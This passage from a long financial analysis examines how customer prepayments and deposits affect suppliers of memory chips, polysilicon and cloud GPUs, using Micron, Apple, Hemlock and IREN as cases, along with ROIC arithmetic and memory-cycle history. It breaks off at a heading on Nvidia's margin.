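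Microsoft's contract with IREN, a bitcoin miner that now also rents out accelerators, has similar terms. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to pay about $9.7 billion to use GB300 systems in Texas for an average of five years, with 20%, or about $1.9 billion, paid in advance. IREN agreed to buy the GPUs and related equipment from Dell for about $5.8 billion, so the advance covers roughly a third of the equipment cost.

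Microsoft can end the contract if IREN misses its delivery dates, so until the machines are running, the remaining $7.8 billion depends on builders, power companies and Dell as well as on Microsoft. Microsoft also takes a risk, because if IREN failed before crediting the whole advance, Microsoft would have only a claim for the balance, possibly ranking behind lenders whose loans were secured on the GPUs.

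### Apple's flash memory contracts of 2005

Apple made the best-known prepayments of this kind, to secure NAND for its iPod music players. In November 2005 it announced agreements with Hynix, Intel, Micron, Samsung and Toshiba that would run through 2010, and it planned to prepay a total of $1.25 billion within three months (Apple 2005).

The supply agreement between Micron and Apple is public, though many volumes, prices and percentages are removed. Apple had to prepay Micron $250 million for chips once Micron and Intel had formed a joint venture to make NAND. Micron was to own 51% of the venture and receive 51% of its wafers. If Micron's share of the wafers changed, the prepayment and the volumes Micron had promised Apple would change in proportion.

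Micron kept any interest on Apple's prepayment. From a set date, it credited the prepayment dollar for dollar against Apple's purchases, up to a fixed percentage each year, and carried any unused credit into the next year. It had to repay whatever remained within 30 days of the end of the contract.

If Micron delivered too few chips, it had to refund part of the prepayment, based partly on what Apple paid for replacements. Larger penalties applied if Micron had the chips but failed to supply them to Apple. If those penalties passed a lifetime cap, Micron also had to return all the prepayment it still held.

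Micron's protection was weaker. Apple had to buy Micron's chips only if they passed Apple's tests, met the agreed specifications and were available on time. Apple paid the contract price or a market benchmark, whichever was lower, and there was apparently no minimum price. Micron calculated the price each month and refunded any overcharge.

By the end of March 2007 Apple had used only about $33 million of the $1.25 billion, so its suppliers could use almost all the money for more than a year. In January 2011 Tim Cook, then Apple's chief operating officer, called the deal an "absolutely fantastic use of Apple's cash", according to iClarified's *Apple Spends $3.9 Billion on Secret Contracts* (2011). By then Apple had committed $3.9 billion to further component contracts over two years.

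Cook was praising his own company's decision, but the new contracts suggest he meant it. But the Apple agreements are weak evidence that a buyer will honour a contract after prices collapse, because the price Apple paid fell with the market price.

### Hemlock's polysilicon contracts

The solar industry tested fixed-price contracts. Hemlock Semiconductor, based in Michigan, makes polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar panels. Between 2005 and the early years of the solar boom, it signed four contracts with a German subsidiary of the panel maker SolarWorld for deliveries from 2006 to 2019.

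Under its supply contracts with Hemlock, SolarWorld had to pay for a set quantity each year whether or not it took delivery. It also made large advance payments, which Hemlock credited against purchases, according to the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit in *Hemlock Semiconductor v. SolarWorld Indus. Sachsen* (2017). SolarWorld acknowledged that the advances were meant to help fund Hemlock's expansion, which cost over $4 billion.

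At first the contracts favoured the buyer. Polysilicon was scarce, and an expert for Hemlock estimated that SolarWorld saved $509.1 million between 2006 and 2012 by paying less than the market price. Then subsidised Chinese factories flooded the market, and the price fell below the contract price. Hemlock agreed to a temporary price cut in 2011. When the original contract price returned in 2012, SolarWorld refused to pay it, and Hemlock sued in March 2013.

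SolarWorld argued that illegal Chinese subsidies had made the contract impracticable. The court rejected this because a fixed price exists to protect each side from changes in the market, whatever their cause. It noted that SolarWorld could have asked for a clause requiring renegotiation after a large fall in price.

Hemlock won the entire unpaid balance through 2019, $585.4 million, plus interest, for a total of $793.5 million. SolarWorld objected that Hemlock would be paid for polysilicon it no longer had to make. One of Hemlock's experts had put its lost profit at $378.8 million. But the court upheld the full amount, partly because SolarWorld had gained so much from the contracts in the early years.

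The victory was probably worth little, because SolarWorld's subsidiary had already filed for insolvency. According to Bernreuter Research's *Hemlock customer SolarWorld Industries Sachsen also insolvent*, Hemlock would recover little of the money, if any. A court in Bonn had excluded Hemlock from the creditors' meeting days before the American ruling, according to pv magazine's *Appeals court upholds SolarWorld’s $800 million debt to Hemlock* (2017). The price collapse that gave SolarWorld a reason to break the contract had also made it less able to pay damages.

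The same appeals court was less certain about take-or-pay clauses a year later, in *Hemlock Semiconductor Corp. v. Kyocera Corp* (2018). Kyocera, a Japanese manufacturer, argued that having to pay the full price without receiving any goods was an unlawful penalty, an argument SolarWorld had not made about its own take-or-pay clauses. The court found Kyocera's argument plausible and sent the question back to the lower court.

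Kyocera's case was stronger because its contracts had no make-up rights, which let a buyer credit payments for refused goods toward later purchases. It also helped that Kyocera had advanced some of the money for the seller's factory, since take-or-pay clauses often compensate a seller for the cost and risk of building one. The ruling applied Michigan law and did not decide whether the clause was a penalty. Still, it suggests that a supplier has a stronger claim if the contract includes make-up rights and the supplier can show that the payment reflects a real loss.

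Kyocera and Hemlock settled three months later. In September 2018 Kyocera still had to buy ¥119.9 billion of polysilicon, about $1.06 billion, and had already prepaid ¥33.5 billion of that, according to Bernreuter Research's *Kyocera reaches settlement on polysilicon contract with Hemlock*. Kyocera's *Notice Relating to Settlement of Long-term Purchase Agreements with Hemlock* (2018) said it would give up the prepayment, hand over polysilicon it owned and make a further payment, for a total loss of about ¥51.1 billion.

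If Kyocera had not already written down the advance, that leaves about ¥17.6 billion for the polysilicon and the further payment. Hemlock therefore kept all the cash it already held but collected only about a fifth of the ¥86.4 billion that Kyocera had yet to pay. It could also sell the polysilicon to someone else or choose not to make it.

Other suppliers chose to keep the customer. Hemlock sued the Chinese panel maker JA Solar in 2016 over a 2011 contract, then settled for a new supply agreement running to October 2026, according to PV Tech's *JA Solar agrees to accept polysilicon supply contract with Hemlock* (2016). The German supplier Wacker agreed to new quantities and prices with Yingli, a Chinese customer close to bankruptcy. Wacker suspended its damage claims but kept Yingli's prepayments, according to Bernreuter Research's *Yingli reaches amendment to polysilicon contracts with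 Wacker*.

Micron's largest customers have less reason to break their contracts than Hemlock's did. The price they pay can fall by perhaps half before it reaches the floor, whereas Hemlock's customer SolarWorld was overpaying as soon as the market price dropped below its contract price. They are also likely to be much richer than SolarWorld was, so they could more easily afford to keep paying. But they could also afford a long lawsuit, and Micron would want to sell them the next generation of memory. If market prices fell far below the floor, Micron might accept a lower price, as Hemlock did in 2011, even if a court would enforce the contract.

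## How prepayments change return on invested capital

When a customer pays a deposit, the supplier needs less money from shareholders and lenders to build a new factory, so its ROIC can rise even if that factory is less profitable than the old ones. ROIC can also appear to rise before the supplier has spent any of the deposit.

### A plant that customers pay for

Suppose a memory maker earns NOPAT of $20 billion a year on invested capital of $50 billion, an ROIC of 40%. It then builds a plant that costs $18 billion and earns $5 billion a year after tax.

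| | NOPAT | Assets less other liabilities | Deposits | Invested capital | ROIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plant | $20 billion | $50 billion | – | $50 billion | 40% |
| Investors pay for it | $25 billion | $68 billion | – | $68 billion | 36.8% |
| Customers' deposits pay for it | $25 billion | $68 billion | $18 billion | $50 billion | 50% |

The plant and its profit are the same whether investors or customers pay for it. If investors pay, the plant's 28% return lowers the maker's average return on invested capital. If customers pay, the maker earns another $5 billion on the same amount of investors' money.

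If N is the existing NOPAT, C the existing capital, D the cost of the plant and r the plant's return, then:

**Investors pay: ROIC = (N + rD) / (C + D)**

**Customers pay: ROIC = (N + rD) / C**

A plant built with investors' money raises ROIC only if it earns a higher return than the existing business, whereas a plant funded by customers' deposits raises ROIC if it earns any profit. For example, a plant with a 3% return would be a poor investment, but if deposits funded it, it could raise the maker's ROIC from 40% to 41%. ROIC would fall to 30% once the maker had returned the deposits.

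Deposits also affect ROIC during construction, when a plant ties up money and earns nothing. ROIC would stay at 40% with deposits, but would fall to 29% until the plant opened if investors had paid the full $18 billion. This stage can last years. Micron, for example, expects the first wafers from its two new Idaho factories in mid-2027 and late 2028.

### When the money is still in the bank

Analysts usually leave cash out of invested capital, as in the calculations for Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. That causes an error if the supplier has received a deposit but not yet spent it. Subtracting the $18 billion liability while leaving out the $18 billion of cash reduces invested capital to $32 billion.

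| Treatment of an unspent $18 billion deposit | Invested capital | ROIC |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the liability, leave out the cash | $32 billion | 62.5% |
| Count both | $50 billion | 40% |
| Count neither | $50 billion | 40% |

The 62.5% figure is wrong because the factories, the chips and the operating profit haven't changed. The maker earns interest on the deposit, which at 4% a year comes to $720 million before tax, or about $610 million after tax at 15%. Adding that interest to profit, while including the cash in invested capital and subtracting the liability, would raise ROIC from 40% to 41.2%.

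If the maker has spent only part of the deposit, an analyst should subtract only that part. After the maker spends $6 billion on construction, operating assets less other liabilities are $56 billion. Subtracting $6 billion gives invested capital of $50 billion and an ROIC of 40%, while subtracting the full $18 billion deposit would give an ROIC of 53%.

The maker could also pay the $18 billion out to its shareholders. They would then have only $32 billion invested in a business that still earned $20 billion, so 62.5% would be a fair measure of the return on their money. But customers would be funding $18 billion of the existing factories, and the maker would still owe them that amount, much as if it had borrowed to buy back shares.

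### Debt or operating liability

A deposit is closer to debt if the supplier has to repay it in cash, and closer to an ordinary operating liability if the supplier settles it by delivering goods.

A supplier with an 87% gross margin can settle a $1 billion credited prepayment by delivering goods that cost about $130 million to make, whereas repaying a $1 billion refundable deposit takes $1 billion in cash. In a shortage, a supplier that delivers prepaid goods also gives up the revenue it could have earned by selling them to someone else.

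Some contracts combine the two. Apple's 2005 prepayment to Micron counted against Apple's purchases, but Micron had to repay any balance left when the contract ended. An analyst could treat the part Apple was likely to spend on purchases as an operating liability and the rest as debt.

Micron's new deposits should be counted as debt because Micron has to return them in cash. On Micron's June call, Murphy said they would appear in financing cash flows, where companies also record loans, and would not affect free cash flow. Including the $18 billion of deposits it expected in June would roughly quadruple Micron's debt from $5.7 billion, although it would still have more cash than debt.

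If the deposits in the example are treated as debt, they count as invested capital, so ROIC with the new plant is 36.8% whether investors or customers pay for it. The benefit of the deposits is then a lower cost of capital. If investors require 10% a year and deposits carry no interest, the average cost of the $68 billion of invested capital is 7.4% a year.

Profit above the required return is $20 billion whether deposits are treated as an operating liability or as debt. If they are an operating liability, the maker earns 40 points more than the required 10% on $50 billion of invested capital. If they are debt, it earns 29.4 points more than the required 7.4% on $68 billion. This assumes that shareholders still accept 10%, though they may want more as the company's debts grow.

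### As the deposits run out

A prepayment raises ROIC only while the supplier still owes the goods or the money. Suppose the maker in the example credits the $18 billion evenly over five years of purchases, replaces worn-out equipment so that its assets keep their value, and continues to earn a profit of $25 billion. The table compares this with a refundable deposit that the maker repays in two equal installments. The deposit is treated here as an operating liability to show its effect on ROIC.

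| End of year | Credited evenly: balance | ROIC | Returned late: balance | ROIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $18.0 billion | 50.0% | $18 billion | 50.0% |
| 1 | $14.4 billion | 46.6% | $18 billion | 50.0% |
| 2 | $10.8 billion | 43.7% | $18 billion | 50.0% |
| 3 | $7.2 billion | 41.1% | $18 billion | 50.0% |
| 4 | $3.6 billion | 38.8% | $9 billion | 42.4% |
| 5 | – | 36.8% | – | 36.8% |

Investors gradually take over funding the plant, usually because the maker retains profits instead of paying them out. Credits reduce the maker's cash receipts by $3.6 billion a year, while under the refundable deposit it repays $9 billion at the end of each of the last two years.

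To keep ROIC at 50%, the maker must collect new deposits as fast as the old ones run out. Customers have little reason to pay them once memory is plentiful, which is also when profits fall. If NOPAT dropped to $10 billion, ROIC would be 20% with the deposits renewed and 15% without them.

Prepayment balances can shrink quickly. Micron's customer prepayments and similar liabilities fell from $907 million in August 2024 to $169 million a year later, according to *Revenue and Customer Contract Liabilities*. Micron recorded $778 million of the opening balance as revenue during the year, so it added only about $40 million of new liabilities.

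Customers' financial commitments to Micron under the new agreements grew from $22 billion in June 2026 to $32 billion in September, most of it cash deposits, and some agreements now run into 2031, 华尔街见闻 reported. Customers have agreed to provide these amounts, but Micron may not have received all of the $32 billion.

### What a deposit is worth to the supplier

The benefit of a deposit is the financing cost it saves, minus any price discount the supplier gives in return. The cost of borrowing is a better measure of the saving than the return shareholders require, because the supplier has to repay a deposit even if the plant fails.

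Micron sold $2.75 billion of notes in 2025, according to edgar.tools, a site that reproduces American company filings. Their coupons ranged from 5.65% to 6.05%, while Micron's notes due in January 2031 pay 5.3%, according to a 2026 company filing. All three major rating agencies have upgraded Micron in its 2026 fiscal year, so 5.5% is a reasonable estimate of the interest rate it would pay on five-year debt.

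At that rate, an $18 billion deposit saves $990 million a year. If the maker returns half after four years and half after five, the total saving is about $4.5 billion, worth $3.8 billion when the deposit is made. If the customers buy $20 billion of memory a year for those five years, a 4.5% price discount would cancel the saving.

A supplier that already has plenty of cash gains less from a prepayment because it has no loan to avoid. Micron earned $215 million in interest in the quarter to May 2026 on average cash and investments of about $23 billion, or 3.7% a year. At that rate, an $18 billion deposit would earn roughly $660 million a year. A discount of about 3% would offset that interest.

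Micron's price ceilings may already be costing it more than that. If the market price has risen 18% since the spring, a customer still paying the spring price gets a 15% discount. But Micron also received price floors and binding volume commitments in return for the ceilings, so only part of that discount is a cost of the deposits.

A manager who looked only at ROIC could offer customers far too large a discount in exchange for deposits. In the example, the maker's ROIC is 50% with deposits and 36.8% with investors' money. With deposits, NOPAT could fall by $6.6 billion a year before ROIC dropped to 36.8%. But the deposit saves the maker less than $1 billion a year, so giving up even $3.3 billion a year for it would leave the maker worse off.

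Deposits are worth more to a neocloud because it borrows at higher rates. At CoreWeave's rates of about 7.25% to 14.5%, each $1 billion that customers prepay saves the company $73 million to $145 million a year in interest until it has credited the money against their bills. If it could not borrow at all, the prepayment would also let it profit from machines it could not otherwise buy.

### How prepayments can raise reported gross margin

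When a customer pays long before delivery, American and international accounting rules may require the supplier to treat the advance as a loan from the customer. Accountants call this a significant financing component. The supplier records interest expense on the advance each year and adds it to the contract liability, then records the whole liability as revenue when it delivers.

Suppose a customer pays $1 billion for chips that the supplier will deliver in two years. The chips cost $400 million to make, and the supplier would pay 6% to borrow.

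| Total over two years | No financing component | With a financing component |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from the customer | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Revenue | $1,000 million | $1,124 million |
| Cost of goods sold | $400 million | $400 million |
| Gross profit | $600 million | $724 million |
| Gross margin | 60% | 64% |
| Interest expense | – | $124 million |
| Profit before tax | $600 million | $600 million |

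Gross margin rises by four points although the supplier receives no extra cash or profit. The rule makes sense because a customer that pays two years early probably gets a lower price than one that pays on delivery, and the adjustment brings revenue closer to the price on delivery.

The supplier can ignore the financing effect if it expects no more than a year between payment and delivery. The adjustment also doesn't apply if the customer chooses when to take the goods, or if the advance has another purpose, such as protecting the supplier against default. The last exception requires judgement, so two suppliers with similar contracts could report different gross margins.

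The extra interest can also lead analysts to overstate ROIC. NOPAT excludes interest, so it rises with the extra revenue. If an analyst also subtracts the contract liability from invested capital, the prepayment raises the numerator and lowers the denominator. An analyst who treats the liability as debt should include it in invested capital and exclude the interest from NOPAT. One who treats it as an operating liability should subtract it from invested capital and deduct the after-tax interest from NOPAT.

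The adjustment can be large for a neocloud. The GB300 GPU in the earlier example brings in $27,600 a year under a five-year contract, with one year's rent prepaid and credited evenly over the term. If its owner applied 10% interest to the prepayment, annual revenue would rise to about $29,400 and the gross margin from 34% to 38%. Interest would be about $2,800 in the first year.

The rule would barely change Micron's margin. The company's deposits are not advance payments for goods, so the rule may not apply to them. Even if Micron recorded the $3.8 billion benefit calculated above as revenue over five years, it would add less than 0.4% to sales at the latest quarterly rate and raise an 87% gross margin by about 0.05 points.

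### What happens to the buyer's return

A buyer's prepayment raises its invested capital. Suppose a server maker earns $10 billion on invested capital of $20 billion, a return on invested capital (ROIC) of 50%. It then uses $5 billion of its cash to prepay for memory. The cash was not counted in invested capital, but the prepayment is, because it is an operating asset. Invested capital therefore rises to $25 billion and ROIC falls to 40%.

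To restore the 50% figure, the prepayment would have to add $2.5 billion a year to profit, but it can be worthwhile with a much smaller gain. If investors require a 10% return on the money, an extra $500 million a year is enough, provided that the 10% accounts for the risk that the supplier fails. A buyer that would otherwise leave finished data centres empty could easily gain more.

Nvidia's purchase commitments help its return on invested capital because most of them are not yet on its balance sheet. In spring 2026, it had prepaid at most about $8 billion for supply. Without that $8 billion, its invested capital in April would have been $63 billion, and its return for the quarter would have been 71% rather than 63%. If it had instead prepaid a tenth of its $279 billion of July commitments, its invested capital would have been about $91 billion and its return 49%.

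The buyer also risks losing part of the advance if the supplier fails, and may then have to pay more for replacement goods. If the supplier has a 2% chance of failing each year and the buyer would recover 40% of its money, the expected loss on a $5 billion advance is $60 million in the first year, on top of the interest the buyer gives up.

Credit risk limits how much value a prepayment can create for the two companies together. If a buyer that earns 4% on its cash pays an advance to a neocloud that borrows at 12%, the two save less than the eight-point difference. Lenders charge the neocloud 12% partly because it might not repay them, and the buyer takes on the same risk. The saving is larger if the buyer can judge or control that risk better than a bank can, perhaps because it plans to use the machines itself.

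A bad prepayment can also look harmless in the buyer's later accounts. If the server maker writes off its $5 billion and an analyst excludes the loss as a one-off, invested capital returns to $20 billion and ROIC to 50%, even though shareholders have lost $5 billion. Kyocera took a loss of this kind when it gave up its prepayment to Hemlock.

Refundable deposits can cause capital to be left out of both the supplier's and the buyer's invested capital. The supplier may subtract a deposit as an operating liability, while the buyer excludes it as a financial asset. An $18 billion plant would then be missing from both totals, and the supply chain would appear to need $18 billion less capital than it does. Treating the deposit as debt at the supplier avoids this.

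### Micron's return in fiscal 2025 and 2026

Micron's ROIC was 15% in fiscal 2025 and about 104% in fiscal 2026. The table uses the annual accounts that edgar.tools reproduces, with an estimate for 2026. Invested capital is measured at year-end and excludes cash and investments.

| Fiscal year | NOPAT | Invested capital | ROIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $5.9 billion | $40.3 billion | 15% |
| 2022 | $8.8 billion | $45.8 billion | 19% |
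| 2023 | −$5.9 billion | $47.0 billion | −13% |
| 2024 | $0.8 billion | $49.4 billion | 2% |
| 2025 | $8.6 billion | $56.8 billion | 15% |
| 2026 | about $84 billion | about $81 billion | about 104% |

Over the first five years, Micron earned an average of less than 8% a year on its capital. Counting its $169 million of prepayments as debt changes its 2025 ROIC by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

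The 2026 estimate starts with the $99.3 billion operating income that 박 reported. Subtracting tax at Micron's expected 15% rate leaves about $84 billion. OpenCapital's *Micron Technology, Inc. MU Balance Sheet Statement* lists shareholders' equity of $138.4 billion. The statement is undated, but its growth in total assets matches Micron's September year-end.

At the end of May, Micron had $24.4 billion more cash and investments than debt, including just over $400 million of customers' deposits. It generated another $33.2 billion of free cash flow in the summer quarter. After small payments to shareholders, its net cash excluding deposits was about $57 billion. Subtracting that from equity gives invested capital of about $81 billion. Deposits received over the summer don't affect this result, because they increased Micron's cash and liabilities equally.

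Subtracting the deposits but ignoring the cash would overstate ROIC. If Micron received the $10 billion it expected that summer, the deposits came to a little over $10 billion, and invested capital would appear to be only $71 billion. ROIC would then be about 119%, with 15 points of that due entirely to the mismatch.

Micron's "other noncurrent liabilities" rose by $5.6 billion between August 2025 and May 2026. Most of the increase isn't the new deposits, because Micron recorded it in operating cash flow and the deposits belong in financing cash flow. Much of it is probably tax due in more than a year. Even if the whole increase were customers' money, counting it as debt would lower the 2026 ROIC only to about 97%.

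The jump came from higher prices. In the quarter to May alone, Micron's average price rose by a low-60s percentage for DRAM and a mid-80s percentage for NAND, while shipments grew by single-digit percentages. The company expected its DRAM supply to grow by a low-to-mid-20s percentage in calendar 2026, and its NAND supply by somewhat less than 20%.

If shipments rose 20% in fiscal 2026, Micron's revenue at the previous year's prices would have been about $45 billion. Actual revenue was $133.2 billion. The other $88 billion came from higher prices and a shift toward higher-priced products, though these figures don't show how much came from each. Without that $88 billion, NOPAT would have been about $9 billion.

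| | ROIC |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | 15% |
| Fiscal 2026 at fiscal 2025 prices | 12% |
| Fiscal 2026 at actual prices | 104% |
| The same, with unspent deposits subtracted and their cash ignored | 119% |

Prices and product mix therefore added about 92 points. The result doesn't depend much on the guess about shipments. At the old prices, the return would have been 8% if shipments had grown 10%, and 15% if they had grown 30%. Higher prices also increased customers' unpaid bills, which count as invested capital. Removing $20 billion of those bills from the second row would raise its return to about 15%, the same as in fiscal 2025.

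The order of the rows also affects how important the deposits appear, because the price boom magnifies the error. At fiscal 2025 prices, subtracting the same $10 billion would have added less than two points to the return, because profit would have been much smaller.

Micron still earned a lower return on invested capital than Nvidia, at about 37% in the quarter to May compared with 63% for Nvidia in the quarter to April. Micron had a gross margin about ten points higher, but it also had $56 billion of property, plant and equipment.

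The deposits made little difference to what Micron could build in fiscal 2026, because it generated about $90 billion of operating cash flow and spent about $27 billion on factories and equipment after government grants. It also repaid $9.4 billion of debt in the first nine months. 华尔街见闻 reported that capital spending will rise to about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and be higher in the second, but operating cash flow was $44 billion in the latest quarter alone.

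Grants, like deposits, lower Micron's invested capital, because they reduce the recorded cost of its factories. Micron received $3.0 billion in grants in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, far more than it had collected in deposits by then. Unlike deposits, grants don't have to be returned as long as Micron meets their conditions.

Deposits could matter more if prices fell before Micron had finished its factories. According to edgar.tools, in the slump of fiscal 2023 Micron's operating cash flow dropped to $1.6 billion while it spent $7.7 billion on property, plant and equipment and raised $6.7 billion of debt. Deposits could reduce the need for such borrowing in a future slump. But Micron has to return most of the money in the second half of the agreements, which generally end in 2030, so a slump in 2029 or 2030 could reduce its cash flow when the refunds are due.

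## Scarcity or durable advantage

At fiscal 2025 prices, Micron would have earned about 12% on its capital in fiscal 2026 instead of 104%. How long the higher return lasts depends on whether buyers pay more because memory is scarce or because Micron offers something its rivals can't. The same question applies to every layer of the chain, and it helps to look at what ordinary products earn, how margins held up in the last slump, how quickly rivals can add supply, and how easily customers can switch.

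### Margins on ordinary and advanced products

In a shortage, buyers accept whatever is available, so a seller's most basic product can earn as much as its best. A company with a durable advantage stays more profitable than its rivals even when all of them are sold out.

Memory profits look like the result of a shortage. Micron's unit for phones and personal computers has a higher gross margin than the one that sells HBM. In June 2026 a Korean media report said that SK hynix was slowing its HBM expansion to make more ordinary DRAM. Investors took this as a sign of weak AI demand, and South Korea's main share index fell as much as 10%, according to 凤凰网财经's *全球抛售被点燃，半导体“血流成河”* (2026). But a higher profit per wafer on ordinary DRAM would also explain the switch.

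Leadership in HBM may not last long either. The research firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung overtook SK hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권 and 박, 2026).

Among foundries, by contrast, TSMC had an operating margin of 58.7% in a quarter when analysts expected Samsung's foundry and chip-design businesses to lose money. Intel's foundry was also losing money. If the shortage alone explained TSMC's margin, its rivals would be earning good profits too.

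The gap between accelerator designers is smaller but still large. In late 2025 the gross margin on AMD's data-centre GPUs was below the company-wide adjusted figure of 54%, while Nvidia's gross margin was almost 74%. Both companies were selling to customers that wanted more accelerators than they could get.

In optics, the laser makers supplied the scarcest part but earned no more than the module assemblers, so scarcity had not yet given them much pricing power. In contrast, scarcity seems to be raising cloud rents, as it does memory prices. An H100 bought in 2023 can earn a higher gross margin than a new GB300 on a five-year contract, which would be unlikely if new machines were plentiful.

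### Margins in the last slump

Chip demand fell in 2022 after customers bought too much during the pandemic. Telecom companies cut their orders for optical parts somewhat later. The gross margins below come from the companies' annual reports.

| Company | Before the slump | During the slump |
|---|---|---|
| Micron | 45% (fiscal 2022) | −9% (fiscal 2023) |
| Lumentum | 46% (fiscal 2022) | about 19% (fiscal 2024) |
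| Nvidia | 65% (fiscal 2022) | 57% (fiscal 2023) |
| TSMC | 60% (2022) | 54% (2023) |

TSMC's gross margin fell only about five points, although its revenue declined and some of its factories ran below capacity. Nvidia's fell eight points, almost entirely because it wrote down unsold inventory. Without the write-downs, its margin would have been about 64%, so it did not have to cut prices much on what it sold.

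Nvidia's result offers limited reassurance because the glut was mainly in gaming graphics cards. Its data-centre sales were still growing, and nobody has yet seen how its AI business performs when chips go unsold.

Most neoclouds were too small at the time for a useful comparison, but GPU rents have since changed with supply. Renting an H100 cost up to about $8 an hour in 2023 and about $2 by autumn 2025, after providers had installed many more of the chips. Rents then rose again as demand overtook supply.

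### New supply and switching costs

High profits attract rivals, and they last longer where rivals are slow to build or customers are slow to move.

| Layer | How long rivals need to add supply | What a customer must do to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Two years or more for a new factory | Test the new chips; HBM takes longer |
| Accelerators | Years to design, then a wait for wafers, packaging and memory | Rewrite or retest software |
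| Foundry | Years to build, plus the time to match TSMC's process | Redesign the chip for another process |
| Optics | Months for modules, longer for lasers | Use a second supplier, often already approved |
| Cloud | A year or more for a new site | Move to another provider when the contract ends |

Cloud providers have the weakest protection from competition. A customer that rents an Nvidia GPU can run the same software on an identical GPU elsewhere. New providers can also enter the business, as IREN did from bitcoin mining, and the main obstacles are power and permits. In an interview published by The Transcript Desk (*Gavin Baker on Orbital Compute, TSMC, and Frontier Models*), investor Gavin Baker said he expected the power shortage to start easing in 2027 or 2028.

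Even a strong technical lead can disappear. Baker said TSMC's staff told him more than 20 years ago that catching Intel was "a dream for our grandchildren". TSMC caught up much sooner, partly because Intel made mistakes. Baker put TSMC's lead over Intel and Samsung at nine to fifteen months.

### How quickly high returns usually fade

Eugene Fama and Kenneth French estimated in *Forecasting Profitability and Earnings* (2000) that American companies' profitability moves about 38% of the way back to its average each year. At that rate, a company whose profitability was 60 percentage points above average would be 23 points above it after two years and between five and six points above it after five. Companies that started furthest from the average moved back faster.

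The estimate is based on profit divided by total assets, so it applies only loosely to ROIC. It also averages over companies with very different prospects. The McKinsey textbook *Valuation*, by Koller, Goedhart and Wessels, reports that many companies with high returns keep them for a decade or more, and that persistence varies widely by industry.

TSMC has been one of the exceptions, with a return on equity above 20% in almost every year since the mid-2000s. Micron has followed the usual pattern more closely, with an average ROIC of less than 8% in the five years to fiscal 2025, even though those years included one good upswing.

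### Earlier memory cycles

Micron's annual accounts show how far its gross margin fell after earlier peaks.

| Peak | Gross margin | Next trough | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2010 | 32% | Fiscal 2012 | 12% |
| Fiscal 2014 | 33% | Fiscal 2016 | 20% |
| Fiscal 2018 | 59% | Fiscal 2020 | 31% |

Each trough came two years after the peak. Two large DRAM makers failed during such downturns. Qimonda of Germany filed for insolvency in 2009. Elpida of Japan filed for bankruptcy in 2012, and Micron bought it the following year.

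After those failures, many investors expected the remaining three large makers to show more restraint. Strong demand from data centres supported the 2018 boom, as it does this one. SK hynix's operating margin reached 57% in the third quarter of 2018 but was 3% five quarters later.

### The case that this memory cycle differs

SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030. On its October call, the company said its DRAM and HBM output was effectively sold out until 2029 and that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. 권 and 박 reported that "sold out" includes volumes still under negotiation. Signed contracts cover a little over half its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

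New factories take years to start producing. Evertiq reported that Micron expects production to begin at its new plants in Japan and Singapore in the second half of 2028, and at its first New York plant in 2030. Equipment now takes one to two years to arrive, according to C.J. Muse, an analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *SK Hynix delivered on third-quarter results* (2026). SK hynix argues that a new factory adds fewer bits than it used to, because HBM needs more processing and finer circuits no longer raise output as much.

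Some buyers agree with the sellers. Dell's chief executive warned that the shortage could last until 2030, according to TechRadar's *Analysts forecast Chinese RAM surge through 2028*. Dell buys memory, so it doesn't gain from high prices as SK hynix does, though the warning might persuade its customers to order servers early.

Contracts could also soften a downturn. Micron's take-or-pay agreements should account for more than 35% of its revenue through 2030, and the largest have a price floor. No earlier boom had so much output under such contracts.

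### The case for another glut

Several memory makers are expanding at once. Micron's two Idaho plants and its plants in Japan and Singapore are all due to start between mid-2027 and late 2028. SK hynix plans to open its first factory in Yongin, and 권 and 박 reported that the company is building the shells of several factories early. It will open the cleanrooms in stages and install equipment as demand requires.

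That plan lets SK hynix slow down if orders weaken. But a finished shell also removes the longest delay in adding supply, and if prices stay high, every maker has a reason to fill its shells at the same time.

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the largest Chinese DRAM maker, plans ten factories, with most of the capacity due within two years, according to EconoTimes' *China's Planned Fab Expansion May Weigh on DRAM Contract Prices* (2026). 高启全, a former president of the Taiwanese DRAM maker Nanya, said successful launches could lower contract prices.

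CXMT expected DRAM supply to stay tight through the end of 2026. It is moving into server memory and testing Chinese-made equipment (Li, 2026, *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26*). If that equipment works well enough, foreign export controls will slow CXMT's expansion less. Chinese factories ended the polysilicon shortage in a similar way, although DRAM is much harder to make.

Outside forecasts put the end of the shortage earlier than SK hynix does. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects supply to come much closer to demand in 2027 and the market to pull back in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*). Investors worry that chipmakers' spending on expansion could lead to oversupply in 2028 (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*).

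Small errors in these forecasts would change the result. Micron expects the industry's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by a low-20s percentage in both 2027 and 2028. SK hynix expects demand to grow by a mid-20s percentage in 2027, according to 华尔街见闻. Suppose demand starts 5% above supply and supply grows 22% a year.

| Yearly growth in demand | Balance after two years |
|---|---|
| 25% | 10% shortage |
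| 22% | 5% shortage |
| 18% | 2% surplus |

A forecast to 2030 needs an estimate of annual demand growth that is accurate to within a few percentage points. Micron's 2023 forecast of ordinary profits for 2025 shows how hard that is, although it was too low rather than too high.

Sellers also benefit when buyers expect a long shortage. Duprey (2026), in *Tech Exec Says China Is About to Burst the Memory Chip Pricing*, reports that Acer's chairman accused the largest memory makers of using public shortage forecasts as a pricing signal. Acer buys memory and wants lower prices, so its chairman is not a neutral source either.

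Micron's contracts would not stop prices from falling. The contract price resets every quarter, according to Futurum Research's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* (2026), so it would soon follow the market price down to the contract's floor. If the market price fell below that floor, customers could ask for new terms, as polysilicon buyers did.

Buyers can also use less memory in each accelerator. SK hynix said some customers were moving from 12-layer HBM stacks to 8-layer ones to build more accelerators from the same number of memory chips. It called this proof of strong demand, and for now it probably is. But customers that learn to manage with less memory may continue to do so when supply improves.

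### How much of Nvidia's margin is an advantage

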